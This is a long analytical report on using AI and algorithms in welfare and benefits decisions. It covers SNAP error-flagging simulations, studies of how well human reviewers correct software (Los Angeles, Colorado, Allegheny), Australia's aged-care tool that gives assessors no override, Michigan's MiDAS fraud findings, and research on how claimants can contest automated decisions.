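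The simulation used the public version of SNAP's quality control data, in which auditors recorded each error and its cause. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on cases from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and tested both methods on cases from fiscal 2024. Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags by taking the errors auditors had found, randomly dropping some, and adding false alarms, so no AI system read any files.

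| | Risk-based review | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers check | Chosen categories, such as earned income, in the riskiest cases | The flagged discrepancy |
| Assumed accuracy | Predictions from the trained model | 80% of detectable errors flagged; 80% of flags real |
| Assumed time | 10 minutes per category | 5 minutes per flag |
| Assumed chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
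| Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 |

In the combined method, reviewers checked all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched unflagged cases in order of risk. This brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions below the 6% threshold for the cost share. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk-based review alone reached the target, risk-based review alone cost a median of about seven times as much. In five states, including Nevada, checking only the flags could cost less than the combined method.

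Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions. Reviewing a flag takes five minutes and leads to a correction 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so each correction takes about eight minutes. Checking a category takes ten minutes and corrects an error half the time when there is one, so each correction would take 20 minutes even if every category checked contained an error. If only 30% did, each correction would take 67 minutes.

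Chohlas-Wood varied most of these assumptions, and the median ratio ranged from 2.5 when ordinary checks caught 90% of errors to 14 when those checks took twice as long. In every test, the combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. But Chohlas-Wood never separately varied the assumption that 80% of flags are real. If only one flag in five were real, each correction would take 31 minutes, and some of the four wrongly flagged households might have to send documents to clear up a discrepancy that didn't exist.

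AI also cannot flag an error that leaves no trace in the file. If an applicant doesn't mention a second job, her pay stubs will match her form. Chohlas-Wood therefore treated unreported income as undetectable, which is why flags alone left eight jurisdictions above the threshold. In Massachusetts, flagging every detectable error was not enough to bring the state to 6%. Finding the rest takes an outside record or a reviewer who asks the right question.

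The simulation is good evidence that pointing reviewers to a specific discrepancy would save time if the flags were accurate. It can't show whether claimants would be better off. The public data leave out households that auditors found ineligible, and Chohlas-Wood didn't measure wrongful denials, delays or requests for documents. The costs also exclude building the system.

### Learning when to defer

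A threshold on the software's confidence doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Suppose the software and caseworkers both get 30% of self-employment cases wrong, but in cases about who lives in a household, the software gets 20% wrong and caseworkers get 5% wrong. A confidence threshold would send the self-employment cases to caseworkers first, although that wouldn't reduce errors. *Learning to defer* is a family of machine learning methods designed to refer the household cases instead, by estimating how likely the software and caseworkers each are to be wrong.

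*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic approach to work published in 2018 and 2020, which trained the predictor and the referral rule together. Later methods learn a referral rule for an existing model, which would suit an agency that buys its software from a vendor.

Training data for a system that chooses which expert should handle a case are expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that training normally requires every expert's answer to every example, which for 20 caseworkers and 2,000 old files means 40,000 decisions. It proposes a way to learn from a selected subset of those answers. An agency would also need auditors to establish the correct result for each file instead of relying on its past decisions.

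People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much work a person has already done and keeps the share of cases sent to people between a set minimum and maximum. Its inputs are images rather than case files, but fatigue would affect caseworkers' accuracy too.

### What a backlog does to the thresholds

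Saketos and colleagues study referred cases that have to queue. The cost of a referral then includes the waiting it causes, so the thresholds change with the length of the queue. Suppose one reviewer finishes one case a day, and each day of waiting costs $1. A case that joins 89 others waits 90 days, which raises the cost of its review from $60 to $150. The agency should then grant cases up to 0.30 instead of 0.12, and deny those above 0.95 instead of 0.98.

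The second change is hard to defend. The agency would accept up to 5% false denials instead of 2% because it was short of staff, and two people with identical evidence could get different decisions depending on the week they applied. If the agency never denies claims automatically, it can move only the grant threshold, so the government rather than the claimant pays for the shortage.

Referral rules can also become wrong without anyone noticing. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviewed it. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops referring those cases and gets no feedback to correct the error. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right,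 which an agency can't assume. A simpler precaution is to send auditors a random sample of the automatic decisions, including denials.

Missouri's queue for SNAP interviews failed badly. Applicants had to phone a call centre for a required interview, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that these failures violated applicants' right to due process.

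Callers who hung up usually had to call again, so the backlog created more calls. Daw and colleagues show that the standard staffing formula underestimates the staff needed because it treats these callers as gone for good. Missouri had 200 to 300 people for calls and other tasks, and estimated that it needed more than 400 for calls alone. It can't easily fill the gap with contractors, because federal law requires that civil servants hired on merit conduct the interviews and decide eligibility. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials with other staff while the agency reviews that requirement. Daw and colleagues find that Missouri would need fewer new staff if it shortened calls or made households renew less often.

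In the cost rule, applicants who can't reach a reviewer count towards *b*, the share of eligible people who lose out after a referral. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes, but a quarter of the eligible people referred never reach a reviewer. At the costs used above, the agency would do better to grant any claim with a *p* below 0.65 than to refer it.

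## Whether human review corrects errors

The cost rule above uses a fixed error rate for reviewers. In practice, reviewers usually see the software's answer before they decide, and it can change their decision. They may accept a wrong answer (automation bias) or reject a correct one (under-reliance).

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong answers and replace a share *d* of its right answers with wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

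*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *d*.

If the software is wrong 10% of the time, human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. Reviewers who correct half of the wrong answers and make 5% of the right ones wrong remove five errors in every 100 cases and add 4.5, a net reduction of only one error per 200 cases reviewed.

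### Good and bad advice in Los Angeles

The trial by Gosciak and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. Its 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, where they helped people apply for SNAP and other programs but did not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions were modelled on errors that auditors often find in real cases.

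A control group worked unaided, while everyone else saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set each person's chatbot to one of ten accuracy levels between 53% and 100%.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average caseworker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
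| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers a little, but the gains levelled off once chatbots were about 80% accurate, because caseworkers ignored good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% in the control group. They would have scored 100% if they had followed every suggestion.

The researchers measured the harm from bad advice on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. On the four easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Some of that drop may be chance, because there were so few easy questions and the researchers classified them by the control group's own scores. But accuracy fell similarly on the 11 questions of medium difficulty, from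 54% to 22%.

On these 35 questions, caseworkers corrected about 19% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and went wrong on 27% of the questions where its suggestion was right. At those rates, the formula above implies that a caseworker's judgement would improve on the chatbot's only if the chatbot were wrong more than 59% of the time. If the chatbot were wrong 20% of the time, caseworkers would correct about four answers in 100 and spoil about 22. They would get 62 right, compared with 38 unaided and 80 for the chatbot alone.

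This was a hard test of human judgement because the researchers asked people not to look anything up and picked the most convincing wrong suggestions they could find. Caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question, with or without a chatbot. More than a third failed a check of whether they were reading closely.

They also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual and perceived accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. On average, they reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

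The trial did not test whether showing the chatbot's uncertainty would help, and the earlier research that Gosciak and colleagues review is not very encouraging. Warnings have had limited effects and can make people distrust good advice too. Confidence scores may improve trust without improving accuracy if people and models tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers see more promise in quoting the policy word for word, since a caseworker with enough time can check the answer against it. A list of unverified facts also gives the caseworker something specific to check.

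Nava Labs, which developed the chatbot that inspired the trial, published a more upbeat summary. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. That is close to the trial's average gain of 21 percentage points on a base of 49%. But the average depends on how many caseworkers the researchers assigned to each level of chatbot accuracy, and more than half of those assisted had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the trial's questions right, and 76% when it had to answer them in its own words.

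People also have to use a chatbot to benefit from it. In a 14-week pilot, about 65% of the caseworkers with access used it. They submitted an average of 14 prompts each, and usage fell over time.

### Better than the old files, but no better than the control group

Colorado tested a tool with the adjudicators who decide unemployment insurance claims. When a claimant has quit a job, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker and the employer follow-up questions. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which one language model suggests topics and another drafts the questions. The adjudicator can edit, delete or add to the draft. Because claimants' data could not leave the state's secure systems, the team used small open models and trained them on old cases handled by experienced staff.

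Eight adjudicators alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it. Each of 200 old cases went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six quality assurance staff and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same case and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing whether either had been written with the tool.

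| Comparison | Pairs | What the assessors preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool or without it | 750 | No significant difference |
| The tool alone or the questions originally sent | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31% |
| Adjudicators without the tool or the questions originally sent | 105 | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicators with the tool or the tool alone | 202 | Adjudicators with the tool, clearly |

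The tool did not save time either. The average difference was four seconds per case, well within what chance could produce. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions (4.3 versus 3.8), which means more work for claimants and employers.

Adjudicators who worked without the tool improved on the old files by at least as much as those who used it. They had no backlog to clear, saw each case on one convenient screen, and knew that somebody was studying their work. They may also have been better than average, since the agency did not choose them at random. If the team had made only a before-and-after comparison with the old files, it would have reported an improvement and credited the software with all of these effects. The $130,000 in monthly overpayments that SAS reports for Nevada has a similar weakness because the figure has no comparison group.

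User ratings would have been just as misleading. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, although only half thought it saved them time. An agency can use such ratings to judge whether its staff will tolerate a tool, but not whether claimants will get better decisions.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so could help when a backlog forces an agency to hire newcomers. Their results count somewhat against the comparison with experienced adjudicators, since the assessors preferred adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. The benefit to newcomers is plausible but untested. Two adjudicators said the tool often pointed them to topics they would have missed, and assessors strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their unaided work had been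 weaker than their colleagues'. Because this evidence comes from only two people, grouped after the fact by their own answers, it justifies a trial with newcomers but doesn't show that the tool would help them.

The Colorado adjudicators improved on the model's work, unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles. They left its draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. They had the whole file and knew from experience what to ask. However, nobody had planted mistakes in the drafts, so the trial cannot show how many serious errors they would have caught.

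### Green's objection and the child-welfare exception

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. An agency can satisfy the weakest rules by having someone approve every output. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions have detained defendants whom algorithms had recommended releasing. Training officials and telling them to verify the output reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

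Green's second argument is political. If people cannot reliably catch errors, promising human oversight makes a bad system look safe and lets the agency buy it. The promise also shifts blame from the software to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that trusts its software only if staff frequently override it should improve the software or stop using it.

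Green wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they use the algorithm. He does not want to remove people from decisions.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score of 1 to 20 for most reports. A technical fault, discovered later, distorted some of the scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this as a natural experiment.

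Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results mostly supported their decisions to investigate the underestimated reports, since more than half of these investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

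Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Above a certain threshold, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all reports shown above it and 57% of those the fault had wrongly put there. So they noticed some of the false alarms but still investigated most of the families affected. At lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated ones. A benefits agency should worry most about this kind of error, because it can bring innocent claimants under suspicion.

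The type of mistake probably explains much of the difference from Los Angeles. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries had fed the model wrong inputs, such as a zero for a family that had a history with the service. Staff could still see the correct records, hear what the caller said and draw on training from before the score existed. A bad prediction made from correct data would be much harder to spot. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had only their memory of the rules to check a convincing wrong answer against.

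Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to the many studies with contrary findings. The two positions can largely be reconciled, because reviewers seem able to correct errors that they can check for themselves. An agency that relies on reviewers should therefore have to show, as Green proposes, that they can correct errors in its own cases. Even perfect reviewers would not resolve all of his objection. Dutch officials examined by hand every file that the risk model selected, but parents still lost whole benefits over small faults because the officials were applying a ruinous rule.

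### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer corrects a wrong output only if she examines it, has access to the evidence against it, recognises the conflict and can change the result. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, she corrects about 41% of the errors (0.8⁴). If any step is impossible, she corrects none.

Reviewers need time to catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on software. An agency that buys a tool to save staff time should therefore decide beforehand how many minutes to leave for each review, and check that caseloads allow it.

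A reviewer needs the original evidence. If she reads only a language model's summary of the file, she cannot notice what the summary left out. An explanation of the output is a poor substitute for the evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County, but might also have discouraged staff from looking at the underlying records.

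A reviewer should reach her own view before she sees the software's. In early experiments that Green cites, people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision first. Suppose a reviewer is wrong in 20% of yes-or-no cases and the software in 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 3% of cases, and they disagree in 29%. The agency can look more closely at the cases where they disagree. If the reviewer sees the software's answer first and goes along with it, the error rate stays at 15%.

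A reviewer who judges a case independently has to work through all of it, so the software saves little time, and an agency may have to reserve the method for proposed denials and debts. The reviewer and the software may also make the same mistakes, for instance by misapplying the same ambiguous rule, and then they will agree on the wrong answer more than 3% of the time.

A reviewer needs the authority to override the software, and she must not be penalized for using it. If her manager will blame her for a mistaken override but not for a mistake she shares with the software, going along with it is safer for her, even when she thinks it is 70% likely to be wrong about a claimant. Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides in only one direction, as Allegheny County did, creates a milder version of this problem. An agency that requires written reasons for rejecting the software's output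 should also require them for accepting it.

To learn whether reviewers correct errors, the agency has to compare their decisions with correct answers, for example by planting known errors among the files. Some of the guidance that Green examined treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. But reviewers can also disagree with the software often and be wrong, so a target for overrides would not ensure that they correct errors.

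### An assessor who cannot change the result

In Australia's aged care system, human reviewers lack the authority they need to correct errors. Support at Home, a home care program for older people, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm to sort people into funding levels. A separate algorithm rates how urgently each person needs help.

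Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that a person still visits the applicant at home, although critics have compared the tool to Robodebt. That person has better evidence than almost any reviewer described so far, but can't act on it if they think the result is wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The Ombudsman wants the law changed so that officials can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) drew a similar lesson from a visa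 case, arguing that agencies have to be willing to check automated decisions.

The lack of an override was deliberate. The Aged Care Guide reports that an earlier version had one, and that providers and consumer advocates had no say in its removal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email from 14 October 2025, about two weeks before Support at Home began, in which officials settled "dot points on override".

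The department argues that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. It also cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why the Aged Care Guide's report on a Senate hearing says the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The department had tested the questions, but apparently not the final method of turning answers into funding. The Ombudsman did not examine how often the results are wrong, so the size of the problem is unknown.

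The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also blamed assessors for incorrect results, although it does not let them correct the tool's mistakes. This closely resembles the shift of blame that Green describes. Not letting assessors correct the tool also creates a bad incentive, because they can change a result only by entering different answers. If some assessors do this, applicants with the same needs will still get different funding, and the department's records of those needs will be wrong.

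In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) writes that reviewers have no more freedom than assessors. She says they can only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool, and that a review may take up to 90 days. She relies on media reports, but the Ombudsman's findings support her claim about assessors. On reviews, the department points to an escalation process for complex cases, but this is narrower than the Ombudsman's recommended power to substitute a decision.

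Reassessing someone with the same tool can correct wrong answers, but not flaws in the algorithm. If the first assessor misunderstood how often a man falls, a new interview may correct this. But if the algorithm gives falls too little weight, the same answers will produce the same result. Suppose that 40 of every 100 wrong results come from wrong answers and 60 from the algorithm's weights. Even flawless reassessments would correct only the 40.

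Pressure for change has grown since the Ombudsman's report. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. A bill to restore the override passed the Senate but has since stalled, according to Aged Care Insite. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

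The government's concern about consistency is reasonable. The Colorado trial found marked differences in quality between adjudicators, and an unrestricted override could favour people who happen to get a generous assessor. But the department could test whether overrides would do more good than harm by asking assessors to record the funding level they would choose before they see the tool's result. Clinicians could then compare the two without knowing which is which, as Colorado's assessors did with the drafts. Until the department has such evidence, a total ban on overrides is hard to defend, because some of the tool's results will certainly be wrong.

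### The planned disability tool

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving in the same direction. In December 2025 the MP Andrew Wilkie responded to news that the scheme would largely automate people's support plans from mid-2026 and sharply reduce human discretion. The timetable seems to have slipped, since *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, September 2026) still described the algorithm as one the government planned to use. It also reported that nobody had yet validated the algorithm and that Australia's medical device regulator had not approved it.

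The government also wants the scheme to cost less. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported in August that a reform bill was about to pass, largely keeping cuts from a budget that forecast A$37.8 billion in savings over four years. An algorithm that underestimates people's needs would help deliver those savings, so the government has less reason to look for underestimates than for overestimates.

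Chaney says that even the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT, will only be able to tell the agency to reassess the person and enter the answers into the tool again. If the final rules work that way, the tribunal will no longer be able to offer full merits review of a plan. It could accept a claimant's medical evidence and find that the plan was far too small, but the same algorithm would still set the new amount.

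## Reasons and records that a claimant can contest

Even a reviewer who is free to change a decision needs a reason to, and usually the claimant has to supply it. She can do that only if she knows which facts the agency relied on, where it got them and which rule it applied. Michigan's unemployment agency gave people very little of this information when it used its MiDAS software to accuse them of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

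### Accused without particulars

MiDAS compared people's claims with records from employers and other agencies. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarises an early appeal, in which the court took the claimants' allegations as true. The claimants alleged that the software found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter when they had earned some. If so, it would have found fraud when someone worked in January, lost the job in February and truthfully reported no earnings in March.

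The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account. It included a yes-or-no question about whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the questionnaire did not give the agency's grounds for suspicion. Some questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used, because the software was reviewing claims from the previous six years.

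Claimants who did not return the questionnaire, or who gave certain answers, were found to have committed fraud, according to the 2023 appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). The agency then sent a notice of determination, and the finding became final unless the claimant protested within 30 days. Midpage, a site that summarises court cases, puts the penalty at four times the overpayment. The state could also garnish wages and seize tax refunds. Staff could have carried out most stages of the process themselves, but the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

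The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* cites testimony from an agency lawyer that he advised against the automated fraud rules because fraud findings needed substantial evidence. The director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor warned her that automated systems were not allowed to make these findings. The opinion also gives reason to doubt the well-known statistic that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, because the claimants' lawyers had taken it from news articles and the state never produced the audit report they cited.

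The courts did not settle what a notice must contain. The district court ruled that the questionnaires failed to tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. It thought the later notices described the overpayments adequately but came too late. The appeals court said the four remaining claimants had received their notices months or years before the state took any money, and could have appealed. It gave two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such forms were unconstitutional, and it did not decide whether they were. But a right to appeal within 30 days does little to help someone who hasn't seen the message or can't tell what she is accused of doing.

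In a separate case, Bauserman, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement received final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. The class had about 3,000 members (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), so an equal split would give each about $6,700 before legal fees. Most of the roughly 40,000 people accused did not qualify, because the settlement covered only people whose money the state had taken without giving them a chance to present evidence (Michigan Public, 2023).

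Disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas also could not find out how their states' formulas had cut the care they received at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists both lawsuits, K.W. v. Armstrong in Idaho and Ledgerwood in Arkansas, among those in which claimants gained full access to the system's workings and won. Idaho disclosed its method and Arkansas changed its program, but only after people sued.

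### Why an explanation is not yet a ground of appeal

Suppose the agency tells the SNAP claimant with irregular warehouse shifts that her benefit fell because her March income was too high. She can understand this reason, but to challenge it she needs the figure the agency used ($1,900), its source (her employer's filing) and the pay dates it covers.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contestability from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the current decision is right. For example, "You would qualify if you earned $200 less" is recourse, but it does not help a claimant whose employer reported the wrong earnings.

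Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether three of the many methods for explaining what a machine learning model does can give a person grounds to overturn a decision. The examples in the table are invented and concern a parent whose childcare claim a model has flagged.

| Method | What it produces | Example | The most it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A similar file that would get the other result | The model flags her at 10.1 km from the nursery but would not at 9.9 km | The model decides some similar file wrongly |
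| LIME | A simple formula that imitates the model for files like hers | Sending more payslips raises her score | The model gets the probability wrong for some similar file |
| Anchors | Conditions that nearly guarantee the result, whatever else is in the file | The model flags almost everyone like her who has two employers | The model decides some similar file wrongly |

Each result is useful only if it conflicts with common sense. Suppose the model flags this parent but passes an otherwise identical one who lives 200 metres away. The two should presumably be treated the same, so the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be passing the other parent. LIME, which runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a file and fits a straight-line formula to the results, provides even weaker evidence. If that formula shows that extra payslips raise the score, the model's estimates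 are probably off somewhere, but an accurate estimate for this parent might still be high enough to flag her.

Common sense can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. Benefit law has many similar cutoffs, such as an income limit that disqualifies a household for being a dollar over.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

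Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make a decision-maker reverse a decision by its own standards: wrong inputs, overlooked evidence and predictive multiplicity.

If an input such as a wage is wrong, the claimant has to prove the correct value and show that it changes the result. With a rule engine, the agency can enter the correct wage and rerun the calculation. With a predictive model, the claimant needs a way to run the model on other values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*. Their argument assumes that the model is otherwise right, which an agency can hardly deny after relying on it.

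Overlooked evidence is evidence the system never considered, such as a contract showing when a claimant's job began. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of additional evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who ignores it. But the software may have no field for a contract, so the claimant has to explain why it matters and a person has to weigh it.

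Predictive multiplicity gives a minimum for the chance that a model has misjudged the recorded data:

P(the model is wrong about her data) ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag her, share that do not).

In the earlier example, six of ten equally accurate models flag a claimant and four do not. The minimum is 40% because, whichever answer the data support, at least four of the ten models give the other one. The agency might have installed any of the ten.

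This is weaker evidence than an error in the input data. The minimum cannot exceed 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a decision is more likely wrong than right. If all ten models make the same mistake, the minimum is zero. It also assumes that the claimant's data are correct. She could use it to argue that a flag deserves little weight, but not to prove that she was paid the right amount.

A claimant can also contest a benefits decision on the grounds that the agency applied the wrong legal rule or an outdated version of the right one. A framework built for predictions does not cover this kind of challenge. The claimant can discover any such error only if the agency identifies the rule it applied.

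### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they expect less from them. They require only that a counterfactual provide evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to make the agency review the decision but not necessarily enough to overturn it.

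By that standard, counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. If a Dutch parent could have changed only the nationality field in her file and seen her risk score fall, she would have had direct evidence that the system used nationality, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so the two papers disagree less than it might seem.

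Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so an agency that chooses which to disclose can pick a harmless one. A model may also penalise a combination of characteristics, such as being both foreign and a single parent, without penalising either alone. With *k* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to test, which is 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

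Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. Their example is a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She will notice the mistake only if the explanation mentions that ratio, but she could spot it at once if the bank showed her its figures.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own changes and test a limited number of them, with help from a caseworker. Claimants may need this help just as a patient with a headache may know all her own habits but still need a doctor to ask about the relevant one. Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions. If an official makes the final decision, the claimant also needs to know how the official interpreted the software's output.

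### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in areas including benefits, jobs, housing and policing. Of the 120 that had ended, people who obtained evidence about how the system had treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%). Those without such evidence succeeded in one of 11 (9%). In that case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

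The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People with access to evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. All four people who had received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence lost.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. Organisations facing embarrassing documents often settle, and Stewart counts a settlement of $50,000 or more as a success.

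The coding makes this worse. Stewart coded every case alone and checked the results by recoding 50 of them two weeks later, which tests consistency but not whether another researcher would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. A case could therefore count as having access because it was strong. Stewart's tables also give different counts, 11 and 13, of the finished cases that lacked access, and the case list records no access for three cases that the text describes as failures despite access.

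Many cases are still pending, including 17 of the 28 without access and 31 with access. If all 17 succeed and all 31 fail, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the gap depends on a few finished cases. Success can also come very late. Stewart counts Robodebt as a success with full access, which came only with the royal commission.

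The figures are consistent with the view that people need evidence to contest a decision. A simpler and better argument for this view is that a claimant cannot show that an employer's report is wrong if nobody tells her the agency used it.

Stewart proposes a right to test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could request access, submit up to 50 altered versions of her file to the same version of the software, and see how the result changes. If a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the spelling of a name, changed the result substantially, she would have a ground of appeal, but the decision would not be reversed automatically. If the organisation had not kept that version of the software, the reviewer would presume in her favour. For people who don't know what to test, the organisation would run a standard set of changes and report the results in plain language.

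### Checking a notice against the law

Software can also check whether the reason in a notice is lawful. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried this for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2026).

1. They split the state's eligibility manual into separate provisions and had a language model, OpenAI's o1, translate each into a logical rule with its citation.
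2. They took 50 published appeal decisions, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. From each they extracted the facts, the outcome and the explanation in the original notice, which o1 translated into the same logical terms.
3. They ran a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once. If the explanation, the outcome and the rules contradicted each other, the solver listed the rules involved.

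In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver found a contradiction and cited the income rule.

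The researchers tested all 50 cases in both ways and report 97.7% accuracy. The only mistakes were in cases about student status. The solver was worse at naming the right rule. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and irrelevant rules, was 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income, a major source of error in SNAP.

The test was easy because reversing the outcome produces letters that no agency is likely to send, such as one approving a man because his income is too high. Real notices have subtler faults, such as being vague or applying the right rule to the wrong wage figure, and the study does not show whether the solver would catch these.

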